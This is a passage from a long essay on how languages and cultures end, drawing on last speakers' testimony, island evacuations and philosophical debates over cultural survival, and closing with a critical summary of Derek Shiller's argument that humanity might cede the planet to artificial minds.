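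Sanskrit's custodians have since spread well beyond India. An essay published by CASI, a centre for the study of India at the University of Pennsylvania, describes a scholar's attempts to study Sanskrit at universities, libraries and traditional schools in five Indian states. The scholar found Sanskrit more easily in Britain and the United States.

### Counting Sanskrit speakers

In India's census, 49,736 people named Sanskrit as their mother tongue in 1991, 14,135 in 2001 and 24,821 in 2011. These figures cannot be a count of people who grew up speaking it, because the number of native speakers doesn't fall by more than two-thirds in ten years and then rise by three-quarters in the next ten unless something drastic happens to the people.

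Hanneder, writing before the 2011 count, found the numbers in such polls implausibly high. He thinks many people name Sanskrit because they want to belong to the high culture it represents. Some families speak it to their children, but the census can't distinguish them from families who only admire it.

The question about mother tongues also misses most of the people who actually use Sanskrit, since a priest or professor who reads it every day will usually give Hindi or Tamil as a mother tongue. Hanneder describes two visitors to his institute, a native speaker of Nepali and one of Marathi, who greeted each other in Sanskrit before moving on to English. If they answered the census truthfully, neither would be counted, though their conversation was closer to how people had used Sanskrit for centuries than anything the question could measure.

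### What custodians could not keep

Custodians preserved the texts and grammar of all three languages, and enough of their prestige that ambitious families paid for their sons to learn them. People who were not native speakers also wrote new works in Latin and Sanskrit, including Newton's physics and Jagannatha's poems.

Sumerian, Latin and Sanskrit lost the children who learned them as a first language, and much of a language's change begins with such children. They misread patterns, invent forms and carry some of them into adult life. A pupil who does the same in a Latin class is corrected. The grammar therefore stays fixed, which helps people read old books, and new usages come mainly from adults who need them for their work.

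Custodians of a language without native speakers also lose the means of checking their own usage. Any Italian can correct a traveller who misuses an Italian idiom, but once no one had grown up with Sumerian, a mistake that every teacher made was in practice no longer a mistake. Michalowski accepts this and sees later Sumerian as changing normally under the rules of a written language, not as decaying. That is reasonable for understanding the scribes, but no later scribe could supply what had been lost about how people in Girsu talked.

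Some of the humour survived. The jokes that farmers told are lost, but the scribes had their own. In a comic story written for apprentice scribes to recite, a doctor from the city of Isin travels to Nippur to collect payment for curing a dog bite. He asks a woman selling vegetables for directions. She answers in Sumerian, and the doctor, who must have studied the language for years, thinks she is insulting him. She has the students chase him out of the city with their practice tablets.

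The surviving version of the story dates from after the middle of the second millennium BCE, when probably few people, if any, still spoke Sumerian in the streets of Nippur. The vegetable seller's lines contain odd syntax, which Woods suggests may reflect the imperfect Sumerian of the city's last speakers. The oddities could also be the author's own mistakes, since by then the author probably had no everyday speaker of Sumerian to consult.

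## What last speakers and last members have said

Nobody recorded what the last families to speak Sumerian thought about giving it up. In recent decades, however, linguists and reporters have interviewed several last speakers, and people from two abandoned islands left letters and memoirs. Most of the speakers came from peoples whom outsiders had killed, expelled or infected with new diseases, so although their words are good evidence of what it is like to be among the last, they are poor evidence of what a peaceful ending is like.

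### Grief and loneliness

Marie Smith Jones became the last fluent native speaker of Eyak when her sister died in 1992. In 2005 Elizabeth Kolbert of *The New Yorker* asked her how that felt. According to Language Hat's *Last Words*, Jones replied, "How would you feel if your baby died?" She told Kolbert to imagine someone wanting to know what it was like to see the baby in its cradle, and to think about that before asking such a question.

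Two obituaries, the Los Angeles Times' *Last Eyak worked to preserve native language* and McKinney's *Last native speaker of Eyak, Marie Smith Jones dies at 89*, leave out the final rebuke, so Jones sounds purely sorrowful. McKinney does say Jones had told Kolbert to buzz off. Jones opened the door only because Kolbert's gift of fresh halibut would not fit in the mailbox.

Jones had spoken more directly in a 1993 book quoted in Cultural Survival's *The Last Survivors*: "I tell you, it hurts. It really hurts." In the same passage she said that she was now chief and had to go to Cordova to try to stop the clear-cutting of Eyak land.

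According to the University of Alaska Fairbanks, disease and abuse by Russian fur traders and cannery workers led the Eyak to move away or assimilate. Many of Jones's siblings died young of smallpox and influenza. She grieved for relatives and land as well as for her language.

Boa Sr, who died in the Andaman Islands in January 2010, was the last speaker of Bo, or Aka-Bo, one of the Great Andamanese languages. Most of what she is known to have said comes from the linguist Anvita Abbi, who describes her fieldwork in *My Life with the Great Andamanese* (2016). Abbi told the BBC's Alastair Lawson that Boa had been the only Bo speaker for thirty or forty years and had learned the local form of Hindi to talk to people. She was often very lonely but had a good sense of humour and a full-throated laugh.

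Boa's friend Boro, the last speaker of a related language, died in November 2009. The Hindu reported that Boa told Abbi she felt very lonely. She sang in Bo although nobody else could understand the songs, and she talked to birds because she believed they understood her. In Down To Earth's *Bo out*, Abbi writes that Boa was also losing her sight, had no children and had lost her husband years before. Any of these could make a woman in her eighties lonely, so the loss of Bo was probably only part of the reason.

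According to PARADISEC's *Boa Sr* (2010), there were about 5,000 Great Andamanese when the British invaded in 1858 and about 50 when Boa died. Killings, disease and forced resettlement caused the decline. The authorities moved all the Bo speakers to a reservation in 1949 and to Port Blair in 1969, according to the Endangered Languages Project. Boa told Abbi that she envied the Jarawa and the Sentinelese, two other Andaman peoples, for having avoided contact with outsiders.

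### Pride in the language

Tevfik Esenç, the last fluent speaker of Ubykh, died in Turkey in October 1992. He was born forty years after Russia expelled the Ubykh from the Black Sea coast, and his Ubykh-speaking grandparents raised him, according to Languages of the World's *Obituary*. He worked for years with the French linguist Georges Dumézil. Esenç was a purist about his language and quickly understood what the linguists wanted.

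Tevfik Esenç wanted his gravestone to call him "the last person able to speak the language they called Ubykh", according to an online biography, *Tevfik Esenç*. Wikiwand's *Tevfik Esenç* describes a gravestone with a warmer inscription, a request to pray for the man who "immortalised the Ubykh language". In Language Log's *Ubykh*, the linguist Stefan Georg reports that Esenç's last taped words in Ubykh were "Here ends the Ubykh language." These words suit a man proud of completing a record, though he may also have been sad.

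Of these speakers, Ned Maddrell, the last native speaker of Manx, came closest to witnessing a peaceful ending. The Manx gave up their language because English brought work and respect, and nobody drove them from their island. Maddrell grew up in the village of Cregneash and later recalled that a boy there who spoke no Manx was as good as deaf and dumb.

Éamon de Valera, the Irish prime minister, visited the Isle of Man in 1947 and talked in Irish and Manx with Edward Maddrell, one of the last native Manx speakers, according to the Irish broadcaster RTÉ. He then sent the Irish Folklore Commission's recording van. iMuseum's *Edward Maddrell* says the van's visit, in April and May 1948, produced four hours of recordings, and that Maddrell contributed a good deal of the material. RTÉ also recorded him at home in September 1968. *Recording the Last Native Manx Speakers 1909–1972* (2019) describes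 the circumstances in which fieldworkers recorded him and the other remaining speakers.

Maddrell left no lament as famous as Jones's. He was willing to teach, and some of the learners who began the Manx revival visited him to speak Manx. Boa had no visitors who could speak Bo. Being the last native speaker of a language is probably easier when other people are learning it.

### A last speaker who said she was not the last

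Cristina Calderón of Navarino Island, in the far south of Chile, was the last fluent speaker of Yaghan. She died in February 2022 at 93. In 2016 she told the newspaper El País that her sister Úrsula's death had left her "with no one to talk to" (quoted in The Brazilian Report, 2022). None of her children or grandchildren had wanted to speak Yaghan.

She was also proud of how well she spoke Yaghan. In 2017 she told reporters that others could understand it but did not know it "like I do", according to Worldcrunch. Two years later, Reuters' *In Chile’s remote south, the last speaker of an ancient language* described her as worried about forgetting words but pleased that one of her daughters had taken an interest. She said with a smile that her daughter "may learn to speak it".

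But Calderón did not accept that her people were ending. Piepke's *The Last Yagan* (2017) reports that when her granddaughter Cristina Zárraga asked whether she was the last of the Yaghan, she answered, "I am neither the only one nor the last one!" According to Global Voices, she would tell people to look around, because the place was full of Yaghans. Outsiders often failed to distinguish the last speaker from the last Yaghan. INPUT Archive's *The Last Trace*, a description of a documentary about the two sisters, calls the Yaghan a people "almost extinguished" and stresses that recording their last voices is urgent.

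Calderón asked Zárraga to write her life story when they first met in 1999. In Piepke's summary, the memoir is mostly about hunting, poverty, the men Calderón lived with and the beliefs she grew up with. As a child she refused to look at a glacier, even with her face painted for protection, because people said it was like a person. Piepke may have picked out the most colourful parts, but the memoir suggests that Calderón was less interested in being the last speaker than her visitors were.

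The Yaghan had suffered coercion too. Piepke writes that mothers stopped teaching the language because Spanish-speaking settlers discriminated against them. In 1935 a boy died in an accident while people were cutting wood for the initiation ceremony, and the police then banned the ceremony. The army later moved Yaghan families to the village of Ukika, and settlers received their land. Calderón's grandchildren may not have wanted to speak Yaghan, but their families had learned long before that speaking it brought contempt.

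Jones hoped that later generations would revive Eyak, so she helped the linguist Michael Krauss compile a dictionary and grammar. A French student, Guillaume Leduey, commented on Language Hat's post about her that Eyak would survive and that she could be reassured. Mitrokostas later described Leduey and Krauss in *Bringing Eyak Back* as the only two fluent speakers. Neither was Eyak, but one of Jones's daughters was helping to run a website that taught the language.

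### Two islands whose people agreed to leave

St Kilda, a group of islands about 40 miles west of the Outer Hebrides, had 36 inhabitants in 1930. They spoke Gaelic, kept sheep and caught seabirds on the cliffs. On 10 May that year, twenty of them signed a petition asking the British government to help everyone leave and find them homes and work on the mainland. Several men had already decided to go. The signers wrote that these men tended the sheep, did the weaving and looked after the widows, so the others could not stay another winter without them.

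The islanders added that they did not ask to be settled together as a separate community. They therefore accepted the end of the group as well as the move, which is rare among communities that ended peacefully. The resident nurse had encouraged them to leave and the missionary helped write the petition, so their agreement was not wholly independent. Those who would have preferred to stay also had little choice once the younger men had decided to go. But nobody threatened them, and the reasons they gave were sound.

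A naval ship, HMS *Harebell*, took the islanders off St Kilda on 29 August 1930. Many went to Morvern on the Scottish mainland, where men from the treeless islands worked for the Forestry Commission. Some missed St Kilda badly, and a few went back for summers during the 1930s. In Tom Steel's book *The Life and Death of St Kilda*, the islander Malcolm Macdonald remembers life there as peaceful and happy. Norman John Gillies was five when he left, a few months after his mother died in a Glasgow hospital. In old age he thought the move had given the younger islanders a better chance in life.

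The Great Blasket, an Irish-speaking island off County Kerry, had about 170 people during the First World War and 22 by 1953. Most of the young had emigrated, many of them to Springfield, Massachusetts. In January 1947 a young man named Seán Ó Cearna died of meningitis while storms kept the doctor and priest away. That spring the islanders telegraphed de Valera that they were stormbound and had nothing to eat. He visited them the same summer he met Maddrell. In November 1953 the government began moving the remaining islanders to houses on the mainland, within sight of their old homes. Seán's brother Mike Carney, who had emigrated to America, had campaigned for the move. His memoir, *From the Great Blasket to America* (2013), is affectionate about the island, but he still thought its people had needed to leave.

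The best-known words about the Great Blasket come from Tomás Ó Criomhthain, a fisherman born there in the 1850s. Near the end of *The Islandman* (1929), he says he described his neighbours so that some record of them would survive, "for the like of us will never be again" in Robin Flower's translation. He wrote this in the 1920s, when well over a hundred people still lived on the island, and died sixteen years before it was evacuated. He was writing about his own generation and its way of life, with as much pride as sorrow, though the line is often quoted as an epitaph for the abandoned island. By 1941 it was famous enough that the novelist Flann O'Brien made it a running joke in *An Béal Bocht*, a parody of Irish-language memoirs.

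### "After this nothing happened"

Plenty Coups, a Crow chief from Montana, told his life story in the late 1920s to Frank Linderman, a white writer and former trapper. He talked about hunting, war and stealing horses, but would say very little about the years after the buffalo disappeared. Linderman reports him as saying that when the buffalo went away, his people's hearts fell to the ground and they could not lift them up again, and that "after this nothing happened."

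The Crow chief Plenty Coups said that "nothing happened" after the buffalo went away, though he went on to farm, run a store and travel to Washington to defend Crow land. In *Radical Hope* (2006), the philosopher Jonathan Lear asks what would have to be true for Plenty Coups to be right. Lear does not claim to know that his reading is what Plenty Coups meant.

Lear's main example is the coup-stick, which a Crow warrior planted in the ground during a battle to declare that he would not retreat past it. After the United States confined the Crow to a reservation and stopped wars between tribes, a man could still push a stick into the earth, but nothing he did would count as planting a coup-stick. He could not fail at it either, because failure also requires a battle. Lear thinks the same loss affected the rest of Crow life. Cooking a meal had been part of preparing people to hunt and fight,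 and courage had meant courage in war. If an event is something that matters within a way of life, then nothing happened after the Crow way of life ended.

A people can therefore survive the end of the way of life that gave their acts meaning. Arnold Hadd made a similar point about the Shakers when he said that there could be no Shaker meeting without a Shaker, since outsiders who sang the same hymns would not be holding one. Lear also cites Pretty Shield, a Crow medicine woman who told Linderman that she was trying to live a life she did not understand.

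Plenty Coups may have meant something simpler than Lear suggests. He may have been describing despair, or he may just have wanted to stop talking, since he went on to tell Linderman that Linderman knew that part of the story as well as he did. Pretty Shield's remark gives Lear's reading some support, but she too was speaking to Linderman, who missed the old West himself. Lear's account is more convincing as a description of a possible kind of loss than as an interpretation of one sentence.

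Lear does not think this loss has to end in despair. As a boy, Plenty Coups dreamed that the buffalo vanished and that a storm knocked down every tree in a forest except the one where the chickadee lived, a bird that learns by listening to others. The elders took the dream as advice to learn from white people and work with them. Lear calls the resulting attitude radical hope, the hope that something good will come even though one does not yet have the concepts to understand it. The Crow still exist, with more than ten thousand enrolled members. But under government pressure they lost most of their land and their freedom to move, so their case, like Boa's, is not a peaceful ending.

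### How far the testimony can be trusted

Loneliness is the best supported of these attitudes. Boa and Calderón described it to different people on opposite sides of the world, and it can be explained without earlier violence. Anyone whose last conversation partner dies will miss talking, even if the language declined through choices that wronged nobody. The evidence for grief over the language itself is weaker, because Jones was also mourning so much else.

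Translation adds further doubt. Plenty Coups spoke through an interpreter and in signs. Boa's words reached the newspapers in Abbi's English, and Abbi told The Hindu that nobody else could help her translate Boa's songs. Writers have also filled gaps with imagination. According to Language Hat's *The Last Man to Speak Ubykh*, the linguist Ole Stig Andersen reached Esenç's village a few hours after Esenç died. John Burnside's poem about Esenç imagines him searching for words in his last months.

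Interviewers can also change how people feel about a language. In January 2006 Abbi asked Nao Jr, one of nine Great Andamanese who still remembered some of their language, to tell her a traditional story in it. He said he had not heard it for forty years and had forgotten it all, but he came back the next day with the beginning. Abbi kept urging him to think about his parents before he went to sleep. On her next visit he knocked on her door early one morning, red-eyed from lying awake remembering another story. He came to love telling them and listened to his own voice through her headphones. He was also lonely and short of money, and Abbi gave him money, but his pleasure in the stories was real. He might never have felt it if she had not asked him to tell one.

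Relief and indifference are probably more common than the record suggests, since few reporters travel to a remote village to interview someone who is content to speak the majority language. In December 2006 Abbi met Reya, a young Great Andamanese woman with a Bengali husband, on the jetty at Port Blair, and they spoke in Hindi. Abbi describes her as "happy to forget her heritage language" but doesn't quote her on the subject.

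## Whether a culture has an interest in surviving beyond its members' interests

If everyone who inherited a language were as content to forget it as Reya is, none of them would have a complaint about its end. Some philosophers think the end could still matter, because a culture's survival may have value beyond what the culture does for its members. They have mostly argued about living minorities and what governments may do to preserve them.

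### Quebec's future French speakers

In *The Politics of Recognition* (1992), the Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor describes three laws that Quebec had passed to protect French. Francophone and immigrant parents could not send their children to English-language schools. Businesses with more than fifty employees had to operate in French, and commercial signs had to be only in French.

Taylor thinks Quebec's language laws are meant to ensure that there will be people in the future who choose French. The province's policies "actively seek to create members of the community", a goal French Canadians call *la survivance*. A government might defend such laws as it defends clean air or parks, as keeping a resource available to anyone who wants it, but he thinks this misses their purpose. Quebec could have kept French available by opening French schools and letting parents choose.

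Taylor claims that a people may use its government to pursue the survival of its culture as a common goal, even if some citizens don't share it. This conflicts with the view, which he attributes to the American philosopher Ronald Dworkin, that a liberal state must treat its citizens fairly but take no side on what makes a life good. Taylor does not say that French itself has an interest in surviving.

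The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas replied in *Multiculturalism*, which reprints Taylor's essay. He argues that governments cannot preserve cultures the way conservationists preserve species. A culture continues only if the people it has shaped find it convincing, and they can accept it as their own only if they are free to refuse it. A state can give them the opportunity to continue it, but guaranteeing its survival would take away their freedom to refuse.

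Habermas is right about guarantees, but Quebec's laws didn't guarantee that French would survive. A girl who went to a French school could still grow up to speak English at home, move to Toronto or vote to repeal the law. The school rule only made it more likely that she would go on speaking French, and any state that runs schools has to teach in some language.

Taylor has a harder time explaining why the rule restricted the people whose culture it protected. Francophones could not choose English schools, though English-speaking Canadians could. Quebec hardly needed to restrict francophone parents if they all preferred French schools. The rule makes more sense if many of them wanted French to survive but saw an advantage in English for their own children. They would then have been like the families in the model of language shift, who could lose a language most of them hoped to keep.

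The philosopher K. Anthony Appiah, in the same volume, asks what people want when they want their culture to survive. He imagines Canada paying unrelated people to carry on French Canadian culture on an island in the South Pacific. This would not satisfy Quebeckers, because they want their own descendants to carry it on. But the descendants may not want to. Liberals side with a daughter who resists an arranged marriage, and Appiah sees no reason to judge differently when a whole generation imposes a way of life on the next. He accepts, however, that adults have to pass on some values, because children do not begin with their own.

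### Members' interests only

On the simplest account, a culture matters only because of what it does for individual people. The best-known defender of this view is the philosopher Will Kymlicka. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thinks people rely on a "societal culture" to make sense of the choices open to them. Such a culture covers everything from school and work to religion and leisure. Someone whose culture collapses loses something she needs whatever she wants to do with her life. If she belongs to a disadvantaged minority, fairness may require the state to help protect that culture.

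The political theorist Chandran Kukathas also starts from individuals but concludes that the state owes cultures no special protection. In *Are There Any Cultural Rights?* (1992), he treats cultural groups as associations that people form, alter and leave. He thinks the state should let groups run their own affairs, even by rules many liberals dislike, as long as members are free to leave.

*Liberal Multiculturalism Reconsidered* objects that people can fully evaluate their values only by comparing them with those of other cultures. If so, a secure culture of one's own isn't enough for free choice. Taylor objects that Kymlicka's argument may justify helping people who now depend on a threatened culture, but not measures to keep it going through indefinite future generations.

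Heyd (2010), in *Cultural diversity and biodiversity*, illustrates the gap between generations with Yiddish newspapers in America, which served the interests of Jewish immigrants from eastern Europe. If the papers had closed before the immigrants' children were old enough to read them, the children would have become readers of English with no interest in Yiddish papers, which is largely what happened. Taylor would count this as a failure of Kymlicka's account, but it is one only if the culture ought to continue regardless of what later generations need, and Taylor has to argue for that separately.

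### A good that no member can have alone

Some goods exist only while people share them. The legal scholar Denise Réaume calls these participatory goods, because people produce them by enjoying them together, as friends do in a conversation. Unlike a clean river, which one person can enjoy alone, a language is of little use to someone with nobody to speak it with, as Cristina Calderón found after her sister died. Réaume argues that only a group could have a right to such a good, since no individual is entitled to everyone else's participation.

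Avishai Margalit and Joseph Raz argue in *National Self-Determination* (1990) that a group's interests are not just the sum of its members' interests, since its culture can prosper while no member's life improves. On this view, a culture's survival can be in the group's interest without being in any member's. But they add that the group's interest matters morally only because of the group's value to individuals. According to Heyd, Raz later wrote that there is no reason to preserve fossilised cultures that cannot serve their members.

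This account explains how any St Kildans who would have preferred to stay could lose so much even though nobody took anything from them. It is difficult to say what they could have demanded. A friend who moves away may leave someone lonely without wronging them. Forcing the friend to stay would not make the friendship continue, and much of the good in a shared culture also depends on people taking part willingly.

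### Value in the culture itself

A person might regret the end of Ubykh even if no Ubykh family were worse off for speaking Turkish. Dworkin took a similar view of nature. According to Heyd, Dworkin thought it would be "a shame" if people let certain species die out, even if those species had no beauty or scientific use. Dworkin also urged readers to take seriously the idea that a species is a kind of achievement, like a work of art, though he did not commit himself to it. Heyd objects that evolution intends nothing and so achieves nothing. This objection is weaker against cultures, because people put effort into making them and often wanted them to last. But Heyd also points out that people may be free to let their own creations die.

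Taylor gives a more modest reason to value other people's cultures. He suggests that everyone could probably learn something important from any culture that has shaped a whole society for a long time. He calls this a starting assumption that only study of that culture can confirm, and he warns that outsiders may have to change their standards before they can judge it. If a culture ends before anyone has studied it, nobody can find out what people could have learned from it.

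In *Rescuing conservatism*, the philosopher G. A. Cohen (2011) defends a bias towards keeping valuable things that already exist, even when something more valuable could replace them. His argument does not depend on variety or on lessons for outsiders. He thinks people can value a thing as the particular thing it is, not only for the amount of value in it, and can also value it because of its special relation to them. He adds, more briefly, that people should accept some things as given and not try to control everything.

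Suppose a museum could melt down a bronze statue worth 100 on some scale of artistic value and cast one worth 105. A curator who cared only about total value would do it, but Cohen would keep the old statue. *Finding Oneself in the Other*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, notes that his bias is not absolute, so a much larger gain might change his mind. His argument bears on Mufwene's request that linguists count new languages as well as lost ones. If Cohen is right, a new language does not fully make up for a lost one, even if it is just as good.

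Consequentialists, who hold that people should bring about the best outcome they can, can count historical significance as part of a thing's value, as *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism* (2021) points out. The old statue might then be worth 120, and keeping it would need no special bias. Quigley (2024), in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, gives a different explanation. People become attached to valuable things in their lives and are hurt by losing them, so there is a reason to favour things that someone is attached to. This explanation is more down-to-earth than Cohen's, but it provides no reason to keep a culture that nobody cares about any more.

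The comparison with statues is limited because a living culture needs people to marry, pray, work and raise their children in certain ways, whereas a statue can stand in a museum without anyone arranging their life around it. Even if a culture is valuable in itself, that does not show that any particular person has to spend her life keeping it alive.

### Duties to the dead

Emil Fackenheim was a rabbi and philosopher whom the Nazis imprisoned in the Sachsenhausen concentration camp in 1938. According to the encyclopedia entry *Fackenheim, Emil*, he largely avoided writing about the Holocaust until 1966. At a symposium on 26 March 1967, he proposed adding a commandment to the 613 that Jews traditionally count. It forbids Jews to give Hitler "yet another, posthumous victory". In *The Commanding Voice of Auschwitz*, Fackenheim writes that this requires Jews to survive as Jews, remember the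 victims, and not despair of humanity and the world.

Fackenheim's argument assumes that a group's history can change what its ending would mean. If Jews everywhere stopped practising Judaism after the Holocaust, the result would be the world without Jews that the Nazis had wanted, whereas the Jews of Kaifeng were not completing anyone's plan to destroy Judaism when they gradually stopped practising it. Because the duty he describes depends on this history, it is narrower than the one Kaczmarek and Beard derive from forebears' sacrifices, and it does not extend to every small community.

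A Christian critic in Myodicy (2003) objects that believers should try to please God, whereas Fackenheim's rule is never to please Hitler. A secular version of the objection is that it seems wrong for a murderer's wishes to decide how his victims' grandchildren should live. The Nazis killed people of Jewish descent even if they had converted to Christianity, so a Jew whose grandchildren live safely as Catholics has not given Hitler what he wanted for that family. Fackenheim could reply that if every family did this, there would still be no Jews. That is a good reason for the Jewish people as a whole to continue, but a weaker reason for any one person to remain Jewish, because one departure would not end the Jewish people.

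Jewish tradition also limits what the living owe to past suffering. *The Holocaust in Jewish Theology* cites a passage in the Talmud, the main collection of rabbinic law and debate, about the time after the Romans destroyed the Temple. According to the passage, Jews should by rights never eat meat or drink wine again, but the rabbis did not forbid it because a court should not impose a rule that most people could not bear. In the same passage, Rabbi Ishmael ben Elisha says that under such persecution Jews ought to stop marrying and having children, so that Abraham's line would end on its own. But he advises leaving people alone, since they would not obey and it is better for them to sin unknowingly than on purpose. Like Fackenheim, he took the persecution of his people seriously, but he drew nearly the opposite conclusion from it.

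### Is there anything definite to preserve?

All four accounts assume that people can tell whether a culture has survived. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron doubts that cultural survival makes sense as a goal. In *Minority Cultures and the Cosmopolitan Alternative* (1992), he argues that cultures live by mixing and adapting, so a government that protects one favoured version of a culture damages its ability to cope with change. He also warns that real communities are less cosy than philosophers suggest, and loyalty to them often includes old hatreds of their neighbours.

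In *Immigration and the significance of culture*, Scheffler (2009) argues that immigration inevitably changes both the newcomers and the society they join, and that attempts to stop this are misdirected. He thinks neither side has a general right to keep its culture as it was. He accepts that people may preserve their traditions by extending them creatively, but he does not think justice requires special cultural rights for immigrants.

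The sceptics' case is partly about definitions. Patten (2011), in *Rethinking Culture*, considers defining a culture as the beliefs and values that all its members share and outsiders don't. No sizeable group fits this definition, because members disagree with one another and agree with many outsiders. It would also mean that a culture ended whenever its members changed their minds. But people who instead say that cultures are fluid and overlapping seem to lose any way of telling a culture that has changed from one that has disappeared.

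Kymlicka tried to solve this by separating a culture's character from its structure. Quebec's way of life changed dramatically during the Quiet Revolution of the 1950s and 1960s, but he thinks the same cultural community continued. Patten finds the example promising but objects that Kymlicka never explains how to identify a structure. Patten proposes that people share a culture when the same conditions have formed them, such as the same schools, media and institutions, even if they disagree about almost everything.

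Patten's proposal works well for clear cases. A culture can survive if people who grew up in it continue to raise and teach the next generation, even when the children reject much of what they learn. If nobody passes it on, it ends. Some cases will be borderline, but that doesn't put the clear ones in doubt. By any reasonable test, Ubykh has disappeared as a community's language, while French in Quebec has not.

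The sceptics are more convincing about who gets to decide what counts as the culture. A government or council of elders that tries to preserve a culture has to choose a version of it, and will probably choose the one that suits its leaders. Parsi women who marry outside the community have reason to suspect this. Jeffers (2015), in *The Ethics and Politics of Cultural Preservation*, nonetheless argues that keeping up a practice so that one's group will continue is praiseworthy, and can even be a duty when it is part of resisting colonialism and racism. His argument is about people preserving their own culture, so it doesn't justify outsiders preserving it for them.

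### When everyone leaves and is better off

Imagine a community of a thousand people with its own language and religion. Over forty years, all of them move into the surrounding society. They know what they are giving up, and nobody pressures or deceives them. They end up better off than if the whole group had continued. No child is raised in the culture, and it ends.

To tell whether members have lost anything, we need to compare their outcome with the whole group continuing. Suppose life in the full community is worth 10 to each member, life outside 8, and life in a community that has lost half its people 6. If half the members leave by mistake, the rest gain by following them, because 8 is more than 6. Everyone has chosen freely, but the members have still lost something, because they end up with 8 when they could have had 10. In the test case, life outside is worth more than 10 to everyone,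 so the members have lost nothing overall.

| What is at stake | Is the ending a loss? | Does it wrong anyone? | What could the group or state do to prevent it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members' interests only | No | No | The group could persuade; the state has no reason to act |
| A shared good | Not to the members, who have found other shared goods | No | Support schools and meeting places if people want them |
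| Value in the culture itself | Yes | Probably not | Pay for teachers, recordings and people willing to carry it on |
| Duties to the dead | Yes, if the dead wanted it to last | Perhaps, if they suffered for it | Appeal to members' consciences and teach them their history |

Kymlicka would first ask whether the surrounding society had put the minority at an unfair disadvantage. The test case rules that out, so he would have nothing to correct. Kukathas would say the members had simply dissolved their association. Under Réaume's argument, the departing members have no duty to stay, because nobody wants the shared good any longer. Margalit and Raz could say that the group's own interest had been set back as far as possible, but that this did not matter morally because no individual was worse off. Heyd accepts that assimilation can be in people's interest when their culture is losing its vitality,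 but warns that in practice this is often hard to distinguish from a decline caused by outside pressure.

Outsiders might lose something when a culture ends, even if its members do not. Heyd describes the political theorist Bhikhu Parekh's view that other cultures help people see the limits of their own, even cultures they would never want to join. This gives outsiders a reason to regret the ending, and perhaps to pay for a good record of the culture, but it does not entitle them to have a thousand people spend their lives keeping it going for outsiders' benefit.

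Cohen's argument implies that the loss is real even though everyone gained, because that particular culture is gone, whatever replaced it. The members had a reason to keep it, but a large enough gain could outweigh that reason. Ignoring the reason would also wrong nobody, just as letting a beautiful garden run wild may be regrettable without wronging the neighbours. On Quigley's view, the loss would depend on whether anyone still felt attached to the culture, as some former members probably would.

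If the culture of Appiah's South Pacific island is valuable in itself, paying willing strangers to learn its language and perform its rites might save part of that value. That would not help a grandmother who wanted her own grandchildren to speak to her in the old language. And if Arnold Hadd is right that only Shakers can hold a Shaker meeting, strangers might not save much of the culture's value.

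Fackenheim's argument applies only if someone has tried to destroy this people. In that case, he would object to their disappearance however happy they were elsewhere. They could obey his command to remember the victims by recording names and teaching the history to their children, but they would still break his command to survive as a people. If their past had been peaceful, only a broader duty to ancestors could make their leaving wrong. That duty is hard to defend in a strong form, because most ancestors gave up some of their own ancestors' customs.

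The ending seems to be a loss that wrongs nobody, except possibly when a people has survived an attempt to destroy it. Even then, a duty to the dead would give members a reason to stay, but it would not give others a reason to stop them from leaving.

### What a group may do to keep going

People who agree that a culture's end would be a loss can still disagree about what anyone may do to prevent it. Kymlicka often supports protecting a minority from the majority's decisions, but he generally opposes restricting the minority's own members. A law that reserves land for an Indigenous people restricts outsiders who want to buy it, while a law against leaving the people's religion restricts its members. Quebec's school rule restricted both outsiders and members, since it applied to immigrants and to francophones.

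Taylor, by contrast, thinks a society with a common goal must never infringe fundamental liberties such as free speech, freedom of religion and the right to a fair legal process. It may restrict less important privileges if it has a strong reason, and he counts the choice of language on commercial signs among these. The Supreme Court of Canada struck down Quebec's ban on signs in other languages, but said the province could reasonably require French on every sign. Quebec then used a constitutional clause to keep the ban for a limited time. The court's compromise was better than the ban because it kept French visible and still let shopkeepers address their customers in English or Greek.

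By either standard, a group may argue with members who want to leave, offer them scholarships and housing, and teach their children its language and history, but it may not lock them in, take their children or lie to them about life outside. Kukathas would let a group expel members who break its rules, but expulsion can be a severe penalty if everyone a person knows belongs to the group. The right to leave is of little use to someone who has no money, speaks only the group's language and has never learned how to live anywhere else.

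Schooling is the hardest case, because adults can use it to influence whether children will later want to leave. Habermas cites *Wisconsin v. Yoder*, a 1972 US Supreme Court case about Amish parents who refused to send their children to school after the eighth grade, at about 14, although Wisconsin required attendance until 16. The parents believed that high school would draw their children away from Amish life, and the court ruled in their favour. Justice William O. Douglas partly dissented because he thought the children should have a say. Only one of them, Frieda Yoder, had told the trial court what she wanted.

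## The proposal that humanity end gently and leave AI as its heir

In a 2017 article in the journal *Bioethics*, Derek Shiller argues that once people can create artificial beings with much better lives than their own, they should let the human species die out and leave the planet's resources to those beings. Philosophers who write about minority cultures, by contrast, mostly ask what a group may do to keep itself going.

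### Shiller's argument

The argument starts from a duty most people accept, which is not to go on heating the climate for our own profit if future generations will lose far more than we gain. This duty is surprisingly hard to explain. A large change of policy also changes who meets whom and when they have children, so the people who suffer in the hotter world would never have existed in the cooler one. If their lives are worth living, they cannot complain that the policy made them worse off. Shiller does not try to solve this puzzle. He assumes that we should not improve our own well-being when this would harm future generations far more than it helps us, even if our choice affects who they will be.

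His main premise, the Future Beneficence Principle, reverses this rule. We ought to make later generations much better off when we can do so without giving up much ourselves, again even if our choice affects who will exist. A choice that determines who will exist makes no particular person better or worse off, so one can't object here that harming people is worse than failing to help them. We can only choose between a happier population and a less happy one, and Shiller thinks a rule against choosing the less happy one is also a rule in favour of choosing the happier one. He adds that almost every policy with distant effects does some harm, so people who counted only harms could hardly adopt any.

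He then makes two assumptions about technology. The first is that people will be able to build artificial minds that resemble natural ones in every way that matters morally, including consciousness, love and the ability to write novels full of self-doubt. The second is that designers could build these minds without most human failings. Humans age, fall ill, want things they cannot have and treat one another cruelly because evolution shaped them to survive and reproduce, not to be happy.

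Land, energy and materials are limited, and Shiller thinks they would support more well-being if people used them for artificial beings. He concludes that humanity should arrange its own extinction once such beings are possible. In a footnote, he says it is about as plausible that people should also replace all the animals on Earth, because wild animals suffer so much.

The weakest premise is that humanity could end this way with little sacrifice. Shiller considers whether the last humans would be lonely and answers that they would have each other and their artificial offspring for company. The premise holds for people who would happily remain childless, but many people want children of their own, and going without them would be a large sacrifice. More than a quarter of the Parsis in Bharat's figures already had fewer children than they wanted.

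### No force and no suicide

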